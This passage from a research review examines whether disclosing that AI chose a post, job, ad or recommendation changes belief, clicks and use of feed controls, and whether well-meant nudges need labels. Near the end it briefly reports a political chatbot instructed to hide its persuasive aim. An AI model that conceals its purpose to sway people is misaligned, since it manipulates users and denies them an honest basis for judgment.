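Across all three groups, 8.2% of students clicked through to the job. The AI label lowered the rate by 2.3 percentage points, from roughly 9% to under 7%. (The paper's introduction gives the drop as 8.2 points, apparently a mix-up with the overall click rate.) The employer label made almost no difference, which suggests that students who aren't told otherwise assume an employer picked them.

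The AI label cut clicks by 4.8 points among students outside science, technology, engineering and math. Among students in those fields, clicks fell by 1.5 points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant either, so this is only weak evidence that the label's effect depends on what students study.

Bana and Boudreau considered three explanations:

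- Students may simply dislike algorithms.
- They may expect an algorithm to invite more people, and so expect more competition.
- They may think an algorithm makes worse matches.

To test the third explanation, that students doubted the quality of the match, Bana and Boudreau asked employers which fields of study suited each job. Students in those fields should have known they were a good match whatever the email said about its source, but the AI label deterred them just as much. The researchers concluded that doubts about match quality weren't the reason.

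The later version of the study, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, is less dismissive of that explanation. Among 4,562 jobseekers, it finds that participation was about a quarter lower when the email disclosed AI matching than when it disclosed human matching or gave no source. It interprets this as jobseekers, especially those with a technical background, forming expectations about match quality, the information the AI used and the number of competitors. If that's right, the effect could last even if people get over a dislike of AI, because they would have no reason to abandon a correct belief that they face more competition.

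### Ads that disclose how they found their viewer

*Why Am I Seeing This Ad? The Effect of Ad Transparency on Ad Effectiveness* (Kim, Barasz and John, 2019) kept the ad the same and varied a notice about the data used to target it. None of the notices mentioned AI, so the study tested the effect of telling people how an ad was targeted, not of telling them that AI chose it.

The researchers first asked 149 people how acceptable they found 30 ways of targeting ads on Facebook. Two distinctions explained most of the answers. People found it more acceptable for ads to use their activity on the same site than their activity elsewhere (4.58 against 3.05 on a seven-point scale). They also found it more acceptable for ads to use facts they had stated than facts the company had inferred (4.08 against 3.11).

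The researchers then tested whether these distinctions affected interest in a product. In one experiment, 449 people browsed a list of films and then saw an ad for a fictitious online bookstore. Interest averaged 3.87 out of 7 with no notice and 3.56 with a notice that the ad was based on their clicks on the same site, which wasn't a significant difference. When the notice said the ad was based on their clicks on a third-party site, interest fell to 2.83.

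Another 348 people filled in a short profile and saw an ad for an art gallery. Interest was 2.96 with no notice, 3.10 when the notice mentioned information they had stated, and only 2.52 when it mentioned information "that we inferred about you".

Telling people that product suggestions were based on their clicks or on information they had shared increased clicks on two real websites where members of loyalty programs spend their points. On the first site, a sidebar of suggested products was headed either "Recommended" or "Recommended based on your clicks on our site". Among 9,079 users, the longer heading raised the click rate from about 9% to 10%, and people also spent more on the suggested items. On the second site, with 1,862 users, the heading "Recommended based on what you've shared with us" raised the click rate from 8% to 12% but had no measurable effect on spending.

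Kim and colleagues suggest that an acceptable reason helps when people already trust the site, as loyalty program members tend to. They didn't vary trust in these two experiments, so something else about the sites could be responsible. The shorter heading, "Recommended", was already a weak selection label, so the longer heading mostly added a reason.

A truthful notice on a feed or an ad would often disclose both something people accept and something they don't. The platform that showed a woman the clinic's ad for blood-pressure checks used the videos she had watched on its own site, which people tend to accept. But it also inferred from those videos that she would respond to the ad, and people tend to object to inferences. A platform that can choose its wording will probably write "based on videos you've watched" and leave out the inference.

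The table lists the experiments that kept the item the same. Only those on the job emails and the two rewards sites involved ordinary choices on a real platform.

| Study | Label or notice | Setting | Sample | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (2024) | Recommended by AI | News posts in an experiment | Two experiments | Belief | Down for true stories, no material change for false |
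| Ma and colleagues (2025) | Recommended by AI | News posts in an experiment | Three US experiments | Sharing | Up for true and false stories |
| Bana and Boudreau | Matched by an AI algorithm | Real job platform | 4,534 students | Clicks on the job | Down 2.3 points |
| Kim and colleagues | Based on clicks on another site | Online experiment | 449 people | Interest in a bookstore | Down |
| Kim and colleagues | Based on inferred information | Online experiment | 348 people | Interest in an art gallery | Down |
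| Kim and colleagues | Based on clicks on this site | Real rewards site | 9,079 users | Clicks on suggested items | Up, about 9% to 10% |
| Kim and colleagues | Based on what the user shared | Real rewards site | 1,862 users | Clicks on suggested items | Up, 8% to 12% |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues, reanalyzed in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* | AI or human adviser | Everyday judgment tasks | One dataset | Change of opinion | Similar for both labels |

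### When people prefer an algorithm's advice

A larger body of research compares how people respond to advice from humans and from machines. Much of it concerns forecasts, medical advice or customer service, so it applies to feeds only indirectly, but it helps explain why labels can have opposite effects.

Algorithm aversion is researchers' term for a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they do better than people. The opposite is algorithm appreciation. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes it as following identical advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm, which matches the design above. Experts in a subject tend to be more averse to algorithms than other people.

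Whether an AI label helps or hurts can depend on what someone wants from a product. Longoni and Cian found in *Artificial Intelligence in Utilitarian vs. Hedonic Contexts* (2022) that people prefer an AI recommender when they care about practical qualities and a human one when they care about pleasure. A "Chosen by AI" label might therefore help sell a running shoe to someone who wants cushioning but put off someone who mostly wants to look good in it. Even for practical purposes, people preferred a human when the recommendation had to match their unique tastes. Resistance to AI disappeared when it assisted a human instead of replacing one.

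Mazzù, Andria and colleagues report a similar pattern from three experiments in *The Impact of Humans vs. AI Recommendation on Consumer Reactions*. For "search products", whose qualities a buyer can check before paying, people found AI more credible than a human expert and were more willing to follow its recommendation.

Two recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, estimate the size of these effects. Both report it as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

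*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favored AI (*d* = 0.27) when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personalization. Otherwise they favored humans (*d* = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales or estimating a painting's age.

By that account, people should dislike AI in a personalized feed, which exists to match individual tastes. But *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which pools 440 results from 76,142 people, suggests this dislike may be weaker than expected. It found an average aversion of only −0.21. The aversion was weaker in more realistic studies and had almost disappeared in the most recent years.

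Another meta-analysis, summarized in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people prefer human advice to AI advice when they have to decide whether to follow it, but show no significant preference when they only evaluate it. The preference was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. This might explain why an AI label would put students off a job but have little effect on someone watching short videos.

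The age of a study therefore matters a lot. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) recounts a well-known 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues in which a chatbot sold as well as professional human agents, but purchases fell by close to 80% when it disclosed that it was a machine. Few people would be that surprised to meet a chatbot now. The basic AI label in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* had no measurable effect, in an experiment large enough to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. Bana and Boudreau's emails went out before most people had used a modern chatbot, so a repeat today might find a smaller effect.

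People may also like a system more once they have used it. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (*Automated Versus Human Agents*, 2025) reviewed 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms in marketing, and concluded that customers may be skeptical of them but value their performance. A label on a feed would reach people who have used it for years, while most experiments show participants something new to them.

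### An algorithm against an editor

Labeling experiments change only what people are told about who made a choice, so they can't show whether AI chooses worse than people do. To measure that, researchers have to change who makes the choice without telling participants.

Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, ran an experiment for over 20 weeks on the homepage of a major German news outlet. An editor normally arranged the articles in the same order for everyone. On randomly chosen visits, the first three articles kept the editor's order, but software filled the fourth place with whichever remaining article that reader was most likely to click. Readers didn't know about the experiment.

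The fourth place got about 4% more clicks when the algorithm filled it. The average conceals large differences:

- For readers with about 50 visits on record, the algorithm's picks got 18.5% more clicks than the editor's.
- For readers about whom it knew little, it generally did worse than the editor.
- During one week, a coding error cut off new personal data, and the algorithm fell behind the editor.
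- On days with surprising news, the editor also did better.

The algorithm won because it could personalize, but the meta-analysis suggests that personalization is where people trust AI least. This mismatch may arise partly because people who say they want a human for personal recommendations are imagining a friend or a good bookseller, while the human alternative on a news site is an editor who gives millions of readers the same page.

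Clicks are also a narrow measure of quality. An editor who put a dull but important story in fourth place would have scored poorly on them. The algorithm reduced the variety of news that people read, and the reduction grew as they kept visiting. The experiment tested only one algorithm, and the findings may apply only to news that depends on advertising, according to a Carnegie Mellon release on the published version, *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (2023).

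### When lower trust is a correction

A label that lowers trust is useful if people trusted the item too much before. Whether they did depends on what they should have learned from the label.

For the truth of a news story, probability theory gives an answer. Someone who learns that an AI system chose a story should update the odds that it is true like this:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{chosen})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{chosen})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{false})}$$

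If the system is equally likely to choose true and false stories, the last fraction is 1 and the label should not change how much a reader believes a story. If the system is twice as likely to choose false stories because they get more reactions, the fraction is ½. A reader who was 80% sure of a story, or 4 to 1, should then drop to 2 to 1, or about 67%. A reader who had wrongly assumed that an editor checked everything in the feed might have reason to go lower still.

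A correction of this kind should affect true and false stories alike, because the reader doesn't know which is which. But in Ma, Huang and Dennis's experiments, only belief in true stories fell. People may have already found the false stories too implausible for the label to lower their belief much, but the label made their judgments of the true stories less accurate.

The label might still correct a different belief, about how important a story is. Newspaper readers know that the top story is the one the editors think matters most, and they may assume the same of a feed. Learning that software put a story first because they were likely to click on it should make them less sure that it's the day's most important news. Researchers who ask readers only whether a story is true would miss this effect. They could also ask how important the story is, or how many other people are seeing it, and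 check the answers.

The job experiment is harder to judge. The same process had selected all the students, so the job was equally promising whichever label they saw, and the AI-label and employer-label groups can't both have judged their chances correctly. But the employer-label group may have been too hopeful. The analysis of one programming job covers 1,589 students, and an email naming the employer as the source could easily have made each recipient think they were one of only a few chosen.

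People who avoid algorithmic matches can also miss useful ones. Horton's *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* found that employers with technical vacancies filled 20% more of them when an algorithm recommended workers than employers who got no recommendations. The workers recruited this way were statistically indistinguishable from those the employers usually recruited on their own. But this was a different algorithm, and it advised employers rather than jobseekers, so the result doesn't prove that the students were wrong to hesitate.

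In the ad experiments, interest fell mostly because people worried about privacy, not because they corrected or misjudged how relevant the ad was. Kim and colleagues checked in advance whether people expected an ad to suit them less if it used their activity on another site. Expectations were almost the same, averaging 4.53 for another site and 4.55 for the same one. Someone who ignores a relevant ad because she objects to the tracking behind it hasn't made a mistake about the ad, and the notice has let her act on something she cares about.

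The label "AI chose this" alone gives people little basis for correcting their judgments, because it doesn't include how well the system chooses. They have to rely on general ideas about what AI is good at. The preference for AI in practical matters that Longoni and Cian found rests on such an idea, which "does not necessarily correspond to the reality", as UVA Darden, Cian's business school, points out.

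Disclosing the system's quality can work better. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read transcripts from a game show and used advice from an AI system to try to tell who was lying. When the system was poor and nobody told them, they followed its advice and did worse than they would have on their own. Their accuracy recovered once they learned how effective the system was. A good system helped them whether or not they knew how good it was.

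Every transcript in that experiment had a right answer, but choices in a feed don't, so a platform that wanted to disclose how well its system chooses would first have to decide what counts as a good choice. It could report how often people click on what the system picks, or how often they say a week later that they were glad to have seen it. The same feed might do much better on the first measure than on the second.

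## Do people notice labels and use the controls that come with them?

In an experiment, researchers can put a label where participants will read it, but on a real screen people have to notice, understand and believe the label before they can act on it. In a hypothetical case where 60% of people notice a label, half of those understand it, 80% of those believe it and a quarter of those change what they do, the label changes the behavior of only 6% of people. A low figure isn't always a failure, because some people may understand that an AI system chose a post and be happy to keep reading, but those who never noticed the label haven't made that choice.

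### Who sees and understands a label

The ad industry already has something close to a selection label. The AdChoices icon, a small blue triangle in the corner of many web ads, means that an ad may be based on the viewer's online activity. It links to a page with more information and a way to opt out. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis, describes Google's version, in which someone who sees a Google ad on another company's website can click a logo on the ad and then turn off personalized ads on that site.

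Few people seem to learn from the icon on targeted ads that they can opt out. For *What Do Online Behavioral Advertising Privacy Disclosures Communicate to Users?* (2012), Leon, Cranshaw and colleagues showed 1,505 people ads with the icon and words next to it. About half remembered the ads, but only 12% remembered the words. When they saw the icon and words again, most thought that clicking would make more ads pop up. More people believed that clicking would let them buy advertising space than understood that it would let them opt out. "AdChoices" was one of the least effective wordings.

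Sponsorship labels use plainer words, but many people misunderstand them too. *Native Advertising, Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception* (Sahni and Nair, 2016) describes surveys that Franklyn and Hyman ran between 2010 and 2012. In the first survey, 42% of participants understood the difference between sponsored and unsponsored search results, and in the second, 36% did. Only 35% said the two were easy to tell apart.

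Native advertising, which copies the look of the material around it, causes similar confusion. Hoofnagle and Meleshinsky showed 598 internet users a blog containing an ad written like an article. The ad was labeled "sponsored content", but 27% of the users thought a reporter or editor had written it.

All these studies are at least ten years old. Since then, people may have become better at recognizing ads, and search engines and social networks have changed their labels several times. The results still make it unsafe to assume that putting a word or an icon on the screen informs people. The AdChoices result is the most worrying for selection labels, because the icon was meant to convey much the same fact in very little space.

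### A label on almost every post

People would probably stop noticing selection labels in a feed where AI chooses nearly everything. Psychologists call this effect habituation. A short calculation shows why ignoring such a label can be reasonable.

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is what someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. An answer that the person could almost have guessed carries less. If a share *p* of posts has a label, and the reader knows that share, finding out whether the next post has one gives her on average

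$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits.}$$

| Share of posts with the label | Bits from seeing a label | Bits from seeing no label | Average bits per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 98% | 0.03 | 5.64 | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0 | Never happens | 0 |

When 98% of posts are labeled, the label carries about a seventh as much information per post as it would if half were. In 100 posts, the two without labels account for about 11 bits of information, and the 98 with labels account for about 3 in total. A platform could convey the same information with far less clutter by marking only the two exceptions, for instance with "Shown because you follow this account, not ranked by AI".

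The figure applies only to readers who already know how common the label is. Someone who thought her friends' posts appeared in order would learn a lot from the first few labels and very little after that. This is a reason to show a notice when people first open the feed.

The calculation also covers only whether a label is present. If the text varies from post to post, as in "Because you watched two football clips", each label can carry much more information. Bits also don't measure importance. For example, if half of all posts had a label saying that the author owned a cat, the label would carry a full bit per post, but hardly anyone would need that information. Finally, the formula doesn't account for readers who skip labels, so it can't predict how quickly people will start to ignore them.

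### What a clearer ad label changes

If people overlook small ad labels, making the labels more prominent should change what they do. Sahni and Nair tested this on Zomato, a restaurant search app, in 2014. Over about six weeks they randomly assigned 265,975 users, mostly in large cities in South Asia and the Middle East, to one of six versions of the search results:

- no ads
- ads with no label
- ads with a small "Ad" label
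- ads with a small "Sponsored" label
- ads with the "Ad" label and a bright highlight around the listing
- ads with the "Sponsored" label and the same highlight.

The order of the restaurants was the same in all five versions with ads. The researchers reasoned that if people missed the small label, they would behave as though it weren't there, and if they noticed and understood it, they would behave much as they did when the highlight made it hard to miss.

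People called the advertised restaurants at statistically indistinguishable rates whether the labels were small or highlighted, and the wording, "Ad" or "Sponsored", made no measurable difference either. But people called more often when an ad had a label than when it had none. The increase was 77%, according to an article published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016), where both researchers worked.

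That increase is hard to explain unless some people noticed the label and thought better of the restaurant because of it. Sahni and Nair suggest that paying for an ad can signal quality. A restaurant that expects customers to come back has more to gain from attracting them once, so its willingness to pay may suggest that its food is good. Nearly all the extra calls came from people who saw the ad, kept looking, and later opened the restaurant's ordinary listing, so the ads did not work by tricking people into tapping them.

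The experiment can't show that most people notice ad labels. Only about 1.1% of users who saw an ad visited the advertiser's page, compared with 0.83% of those who saw no ads, and even fewer called. The results depend on this small group, and everyone else might have scrolled past without noticing anything. Sahni limited his claim accordingly, telling Waikar (2018) that "people who respond to the ad can spot this kind of advertising". He and Nair also warn that the results may not apply to irrelevant or annoying ads, because ads on Zomato matched what people were searching for.

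The wording of a label mattered more in an experiment by Edelman and Gilchrist, which Sahni and Nair also describe. The 723 participants searched the web in a special browser window that randomly changed the heading above the ads. People who saw "Paid Advertisement" clicked on about 25% fewer ads than those who saw "Sponsored links" or "Ads". They also reported more accurately how many ads they had clicked. "Paid" may have been clearer than "Sponsored". However, the sample was small, and the experiment measured clicks, whereas the Zomato effect was on calls.

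A selection label gives people less information than either of these. Whether a restaurant paid can tell people something about it, good or bad, because some restaurants pay and others don't. But AI may have chosen every post in a feed, in which case the label wouldn't distinguish one post from another. The earlier experiments on the phrase "AI chose this" found effects on belief and clicks, but they mostly compared labeled items with unlabeled ones or with items credited to a human.

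### What people do when they learn how ranking works

A more specific notice can change behavior considerably, as Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they built. They analyzed data from 657 people, who each listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. In the first, everyone used the player as they would use a service like Spotify. Before the second, the researchers told one group that the system would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to dwell time (how long they spent on each song). A third group got no such information.

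Every group got random songs, so any difference between the groups came from what people believed about the system. People who had read about likes and dislikes used the buttons on 11.7 songs on average, 1.8 times the 6.4 songs for people who had read about dwell time (the paper's abstract gives 1.9). The group with no information fell in between.

People's guesses about what the researchers wanted might explain some of their behavior, but not all of it. The instructions about dwell time didn't mention the like button, yet people used it less after reading them. They seem to have worked out that pressing it was no longer worth the effort. Average listening time didn't change significantly.

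The researchers also told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. This group liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped more of them within five seconds. People over 35 adapted as well as younger ones. Nearly half of the participants said they deliberately try to influence what their own apps show them, for example by ignoring things they like so as not to get too many of them. The experiment was short and used a new player, and people might be less diligent after a year with the same app.

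People also believed a notice they couldn't check, so a misleading one could work just as well. A video app could tell people that likes matter most while ranking mainly by viewing time. Its users would then press the like button to change their feed and not understand why it stayed the same.

An accurate notice causes a different problem, because it changes the behavior that a recommender system learns from. Suppose a man enjoys 30 football clips a month and clicks "like" on all of them. He then reads that likes determine what he'll see, decides that 30 clips are plenty, and likes only five, though he enjoys football as much as before. If the system shows him less football, that is what he wanted. But if the company uses the same data to predict whether he'd enjoy a football documentary, or switches to a ranking based on viewing time, it will misjudge him. Cen and colleagues point out that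 data collected under one algorithm may not show how people would behave under another.

X's published weights show how large the effect on a feed could be. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, the stranger's argument scored 0.284 and the museum's photo 0.170, mainly because a reply counts ten times as much as a like. Suppose the reader learns this and starts writing "lovely" under the museum's photos, until the system raises its estimate of her chance of replying to one from 1% to 6%. The photo's score rises by 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 to 0.420, above the argument's. She has used the published weights to improve her feed, but anyone who writes posts can also use them to bait people into replying.

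Many people already try to steer their feeds without any explanation from the platform of how to do it. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), people described lingering on posts, following accounts and talking about a subject aloud in the hope that the app was listening. Twelve said they had stopped using a platform, or moved to another, when its recommendations became repetitive or no longer suited them. One did so to "let the recommendation system cool down". A clear notice about which actions affect recommendations would spare people some of this guesswork.

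Messages that a platform places in the feed can also train its recommender system in unintended ways. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform that boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest, between 1 and 5 a.m. Among randomly chosen users who got the boosted videos, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign.

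The likely cause is that some viewers liked celebrity videos more than the system had estimated. It updated its estimate from their reactions to the reminders and recommended more videos of that kind. A line of text at the top of the screen wouldn't have this effect, because viewers can't rewatch it or follow its author. A platform that delivered its disclosures as short videos might well have the same problem.

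### How many people use the controls

Steering a feed through likes takes some effort. EU users of the largest platforms can instead switch to a feed that isn't based on profiling, which the Digital Services Act requires those platforms to offer. The platforms don't appear to have published how many users switch, though they could easily count them.

Other figures give a rough idea of what to expect. The campaign group People v. Big Tech commissioned a YouGov poll of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland, which it reports in *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender*. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* reports a survey of 6,217 people in six countries. Figures on what people actually use are scarcer. Some come from TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, which *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares with internal documents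 released in US lawsuits. Others come from summaries of such documents by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, where Chapman and Steinberg work.

| Preference or control | Share | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Want platforms to stop profiling by default | 61% | Adults in France, Germany and Ireland |
| Say they would opt out of personalized recommendations | About 20% | People in six countries, including Germany, the UK and the US |
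| Have filtered out hashtags or keywords on TikTok | About 1.5% | EU users, March 2025 |
| Turned on TikTok's screen-time breaks | 1.5% | TikTok users, January 2024 to January 2025 |
| Turned on TikTok's sleep reminders | 0.7–1.8% | Same |
| Enrolled in Snapchat's Family Center, a parental tool | 0.33% | Teenage users |
| Chose a non-profiled feed | Not published | EU users of very large platforms |

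The 1.5% figure for TikTok's filters is an estimate. TikTok reported that 2,619,937 people in the EU had used the filters by March 2025. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million as platform details 112 million content* gives 178 million monthly users for the second half of 2025, 8 million more than in the first half. Dividing the number of people who had used the filters by the first-half total of 170 million users gives 1.5%. Some of those people may have left TikTok since, so the share among current users could be lower.

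The gap between 61% and 1.5% could exist even if people mean what they tell pollsters, because someone can want a different default for everyone without bothering to search for a setting. The rows also cover different people and different tools, and few people may need a keyword filter. But if a law relies on people finding an optional control, probably far fewer will use it than the 20% who say they would opt out.

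Platforms share some of the responsibility for low use. Chapman and Steinberg report that Meta's staff correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't use an optional reminder to take a break. At TikTok, managers initially required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%, or 12 minutes a day for a teenager who spends 242 minutes a day on the app. This evidence comes largely from court filings by people suing the companies, which haven't yet had a full opportunity to present their own.

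The steps to reach a non-profiled feed can also put people off. According to instructions from Xnet, a digital rights group, TikTok users have to hold a finger on the screen for a couple of seconds, open "manage feeds" in the menu that appears, and turn off "personalised feeds". They then get a feed of popular videos, which may not appeal to someone who wanted posts from friends. Choosing Instagram's chronological feed took two taps, and the app didn't save the choice, so someone who opened it ten times a day would have needed 20 taps a day to keep that feed.

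People can't use an option they've never heard of. The Dutch regulator ACM found in *Many users are unfamiliar with their rights on online platforms* that familiarity with the Digital Services Act was low among users, and it launched a campaign to inform them.

A recent change in the Netherlands could show how much the design of a control matters. Bits of Freedom, the group that sued Meta, reports in *Meta implements and appeals court orders* that since 1 January 2026 Dutch users have been able to switch to a non-profiled feed on Facebook and Instagram and stay there. Meta could compare the share of users who chose that feed before and after the change, both in the Netherlands and in Belgium, where the court's order doesn't apply. If the share jumped only in the Netherlands, the old design was probably keeping people from using the feed. If it didn't change in either country, most people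 may prefer the personalized feed or still not know they have a choice.

Data protection authorities want the controls to be easier to use across the EU. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in September, the European Data Protection Board asks platforms to present the options equally, not to nudge people toward profiling, and to respect what they choose. It also says platforms shouldn't keep collecting data to profile a person while the non-profiled feed is on. Switching to that feed would then affect privacy, but users can't see whether a platform complies.

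Even an easy switch may not make a meaningful difference. According to *Beyond the Checkbox*, that also depends on whether people understand the control and notice a change in what they see.

### Would a good reason persuade people to switch?

Notices usually explain what a control does without explaining why anyone would want it. A registered experiment on Douyin was designed to test whether a reason makes a difference. In the plan that Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025), in *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, filed before starting, they would randomly divide 1,200 users into three groups of 400:

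1. One group first reads that switching off personalized recommendations can help prevent overuse. A week later, it reads that switching off can broaden the range of information people see.
2. Another group reads the same two messages in the opposite order.
3. A control group reads unrelated text of similar length both times.

The main outcomes are whether participants switch off personalization and how much time they spend on the app. Participants upload screenshots of their personalization setting so the researchers can check it. A follow-up survey four weeks after the main experiment would help show whether participants turn personalization back on.

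No results appear to be public. The study was registered with a planned end date of July 2025, but a copy of the registration from April 2026 still had no findings attached. Studies often take years to be published, so nothing can be inferred from the lack of results.

Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, has to open the settings page to take the screenshot, so no one has to find the switch on their own. Even a clear result could therefore show only that a reason persuades people who are already looking at the control, whereas a notice in a real feed would first have to get them to the settings page. As planned, the experiment can also reliably detect only differences of about 10 percentage points or more between groups, although it could detect smaller ones if very few people switched off at all.

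There is some evidence that the first message is true. In *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers paid some Douyin users to turn off personalization for four weeks and others to stop using the app. Afterward, the people who had turned off personalization used Douyin less than a control group and said that they worked or studied more efficiently. Those who had stopped using the app showed no significant change in use when they returned, and reported worse mental health. Because the researchers paid people to turn off personalization, the experiment can't show how many would do so after reading a notice. But a notice that mentioned these findings would be more useful than one that said only "AI chose this video".

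## Does a choice made for the person's benefit need a label?

An AI system may show someone an item because it predicts that she'll be better off for seeing it. Suppose a platform asks people a week later which posts they were glad to have seen, and starts ranking by the answers. The platform now puts the museum's photo above the stranger's argument. When a woman opens the app at one in the morning, it shows her a health agency's reminder to have her blood pressure checked. When she asks its shopping assistant for running shoes, the assistant recommends the €70 pair instead of the €95 one, and no advertiser asked for any of these choices.

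A label on these items would have no payment to disclose, but it could still state that an AI system chose them and that the company believes the choice benefits the person. The usual reason for a warning, that someone may be trying to take advantage of her, seems to be missing.

### Why she might want to know

Philosophers have mostly discussed this kind of help as "nudging". A nudge changes how options are presented to steer people's choices, without removing any option or making any much harder or more expensive to choose. A canteen that puts fruit next to the till is nudging its customers, and so is a feed that puts a calm post first.

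People who favor disclosure argue that it respects a person's own judgment. An adult may read angry arguments at one in the morning if she likes. A company that steers her away from them without telling her is managing her, but if it tells her what it is doing, it is closer to giving advice. She can swipe past the photo without knowing why it's there, and De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that a nudge can be easy to resist without being transparent. But swiping gets rid of only one post, and she can't reject the policy that put it there unless she knows the policy exists.

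Another argument comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose 2008 book popularized the word "nudge". They borrowed the philosopher John Rawls's principle that an institution shouldn't adopt a policy it couldn't defend in public. A platform could easily defend promoting posts that people are glad to have seen. Hansen and Maaløe Jespersen argue that passing this test doesn't necessarily make a nudge acceptable. People might approve of the general policy and still object to what it does to their own feed.

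In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) asked that individual nudges be transparent enough that "everyone can unmask the manipulation if they wish to do so" (quoted in Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*). An on-demand explanation could meet this standard without a label on every post, because it would be available to anyone who wished to see it.

The explanation would have to include much more than "AI chose this," though. *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation* defines a transparent nudge as one that lets people work out who is behind it, what they intend and how it works. An explanation such as "We rank posts higher when people tell us later that they were glad to see them" covers all three.

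Disclosure also lets people object when a platform is wrong about what is good for them. Suppose a man has family in a city at war. He reads every post about it and sleeps badly, so the platform shows him fewer, predicting that he'll be better off. It may be right that he would sleep better, but he would rather be tired than uninformed. If nobody tells him about the change, he may conclude that the fighting has died down.

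He can't correct a judgment he doesn't know about, so his case is hard to answer without some form of disclosure. Critics of government nudging have a similar concern about whole populations. Schmidt's *Power to nudge* describes their fear that inconspicuous influence is hard to bring under individual and democratic control. A platform that decides what is good for millions of people raises the same problem, and its users can't vote it out.

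### Why a label might be unwelcome

People open a feed partly because they don't want to sort through thousands of posts themselves. In *Requiring Active Choosing Is A Form of Paternalism*, Sunstein (2014) argues that some people choose not to choose, and that an institution that makes them choose anyway, for their own good, is overriding their wishes. The published version, *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, adds that people sometimes pay others a lot of money to choose for them.

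This is a good argument against a pop-up that asks the woman to approve each calm post, but a much weaker one against a sentence she can ignore at the top of the feed. Also, people who hire someone to choose for them usually know what they have asked for, whereas the woman never asked the platform to calm her down.

Sunstein has since argued that AI could make this kind of help much better. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he describes "Choice Engines" that could correct for people's biases and lack of information while leaving them free to choose. He had warned in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) that self-interested companies might use such tools to exploit the same weaknesses. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. If people come to rely on one, a label may do little to keep them in practice at deciding for themselves.

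Notices also take up attention. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested real-time warnings about problems in AI systems' answers, such as overconfidence, and in most of the logged interactions users continued without explicitly responding to the warning. People who rated the warnings found 80% of those about relying on AI for health or legal matters helpful, but only 42% of those about AI presenting itself as human-like. This suggests that people would welcome a notice more on the blood-pressure reminder than on the museum's photo.

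In a discussion of commercial influence on AI answers, *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) warns that too many labels can backfire and recommends adjusting them to the evidence instead of applying a yes-or-no rule. For well-meant choices, a platform could explain its policy once and add a notice only when the policy hides something the person regularly reads, as with the war news.

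### Do nudges still work once people know?

A label could also make the help less effective. Bovens suspected that nudges "work best in the dark". If he is right, telling the woman about the calm posts would make them calm her less.

Bruns and colleagues tested this idea by pooling 117 results from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. Each study compared nudges with and without a disclosure. When the outcome was an actual choice, the disclosed nudges did slightly better, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23).

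That small advantage may not be real. It disappeared in the studies that also had a group with no nudge, and corrections for unpublished results gave estimates from −0.09 to 0.40. The evidence suggests that disclosure doesn't weaken a nudge much, but it doesn't establish that disclosure helps.

About 88% of the results concern defaults, the options people get if they do nothing. In one experiment in the American Marketing Association's *Managing defaults*, researchers offered people hot chocolate with or without whipped cream as the default, and told some of them about the default. Across the series of experiments, defaults remained effective when disclosed.

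Only two of the experiments took place in the field. *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away* tested nudges that made healthier food easier to reach, more noticeable or seemingly more popular. The samples were 589 and 1,090, and Bruns and colleagues put the combined effect of disclosure at 0.02, which is practically zero.

A ranked feed resembles a default, because people get whatever comes first without doing anything. The calm post would probably keep most of its effect if it were labeled. An assistant that talks someone into the cheaper shoes is less like a default. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed a political chatbot's instructions, its influence fell by half, though the instructions included an order to hide its aim. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) leaves open whether nudges in AI-written explanations still work when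 disclosed.

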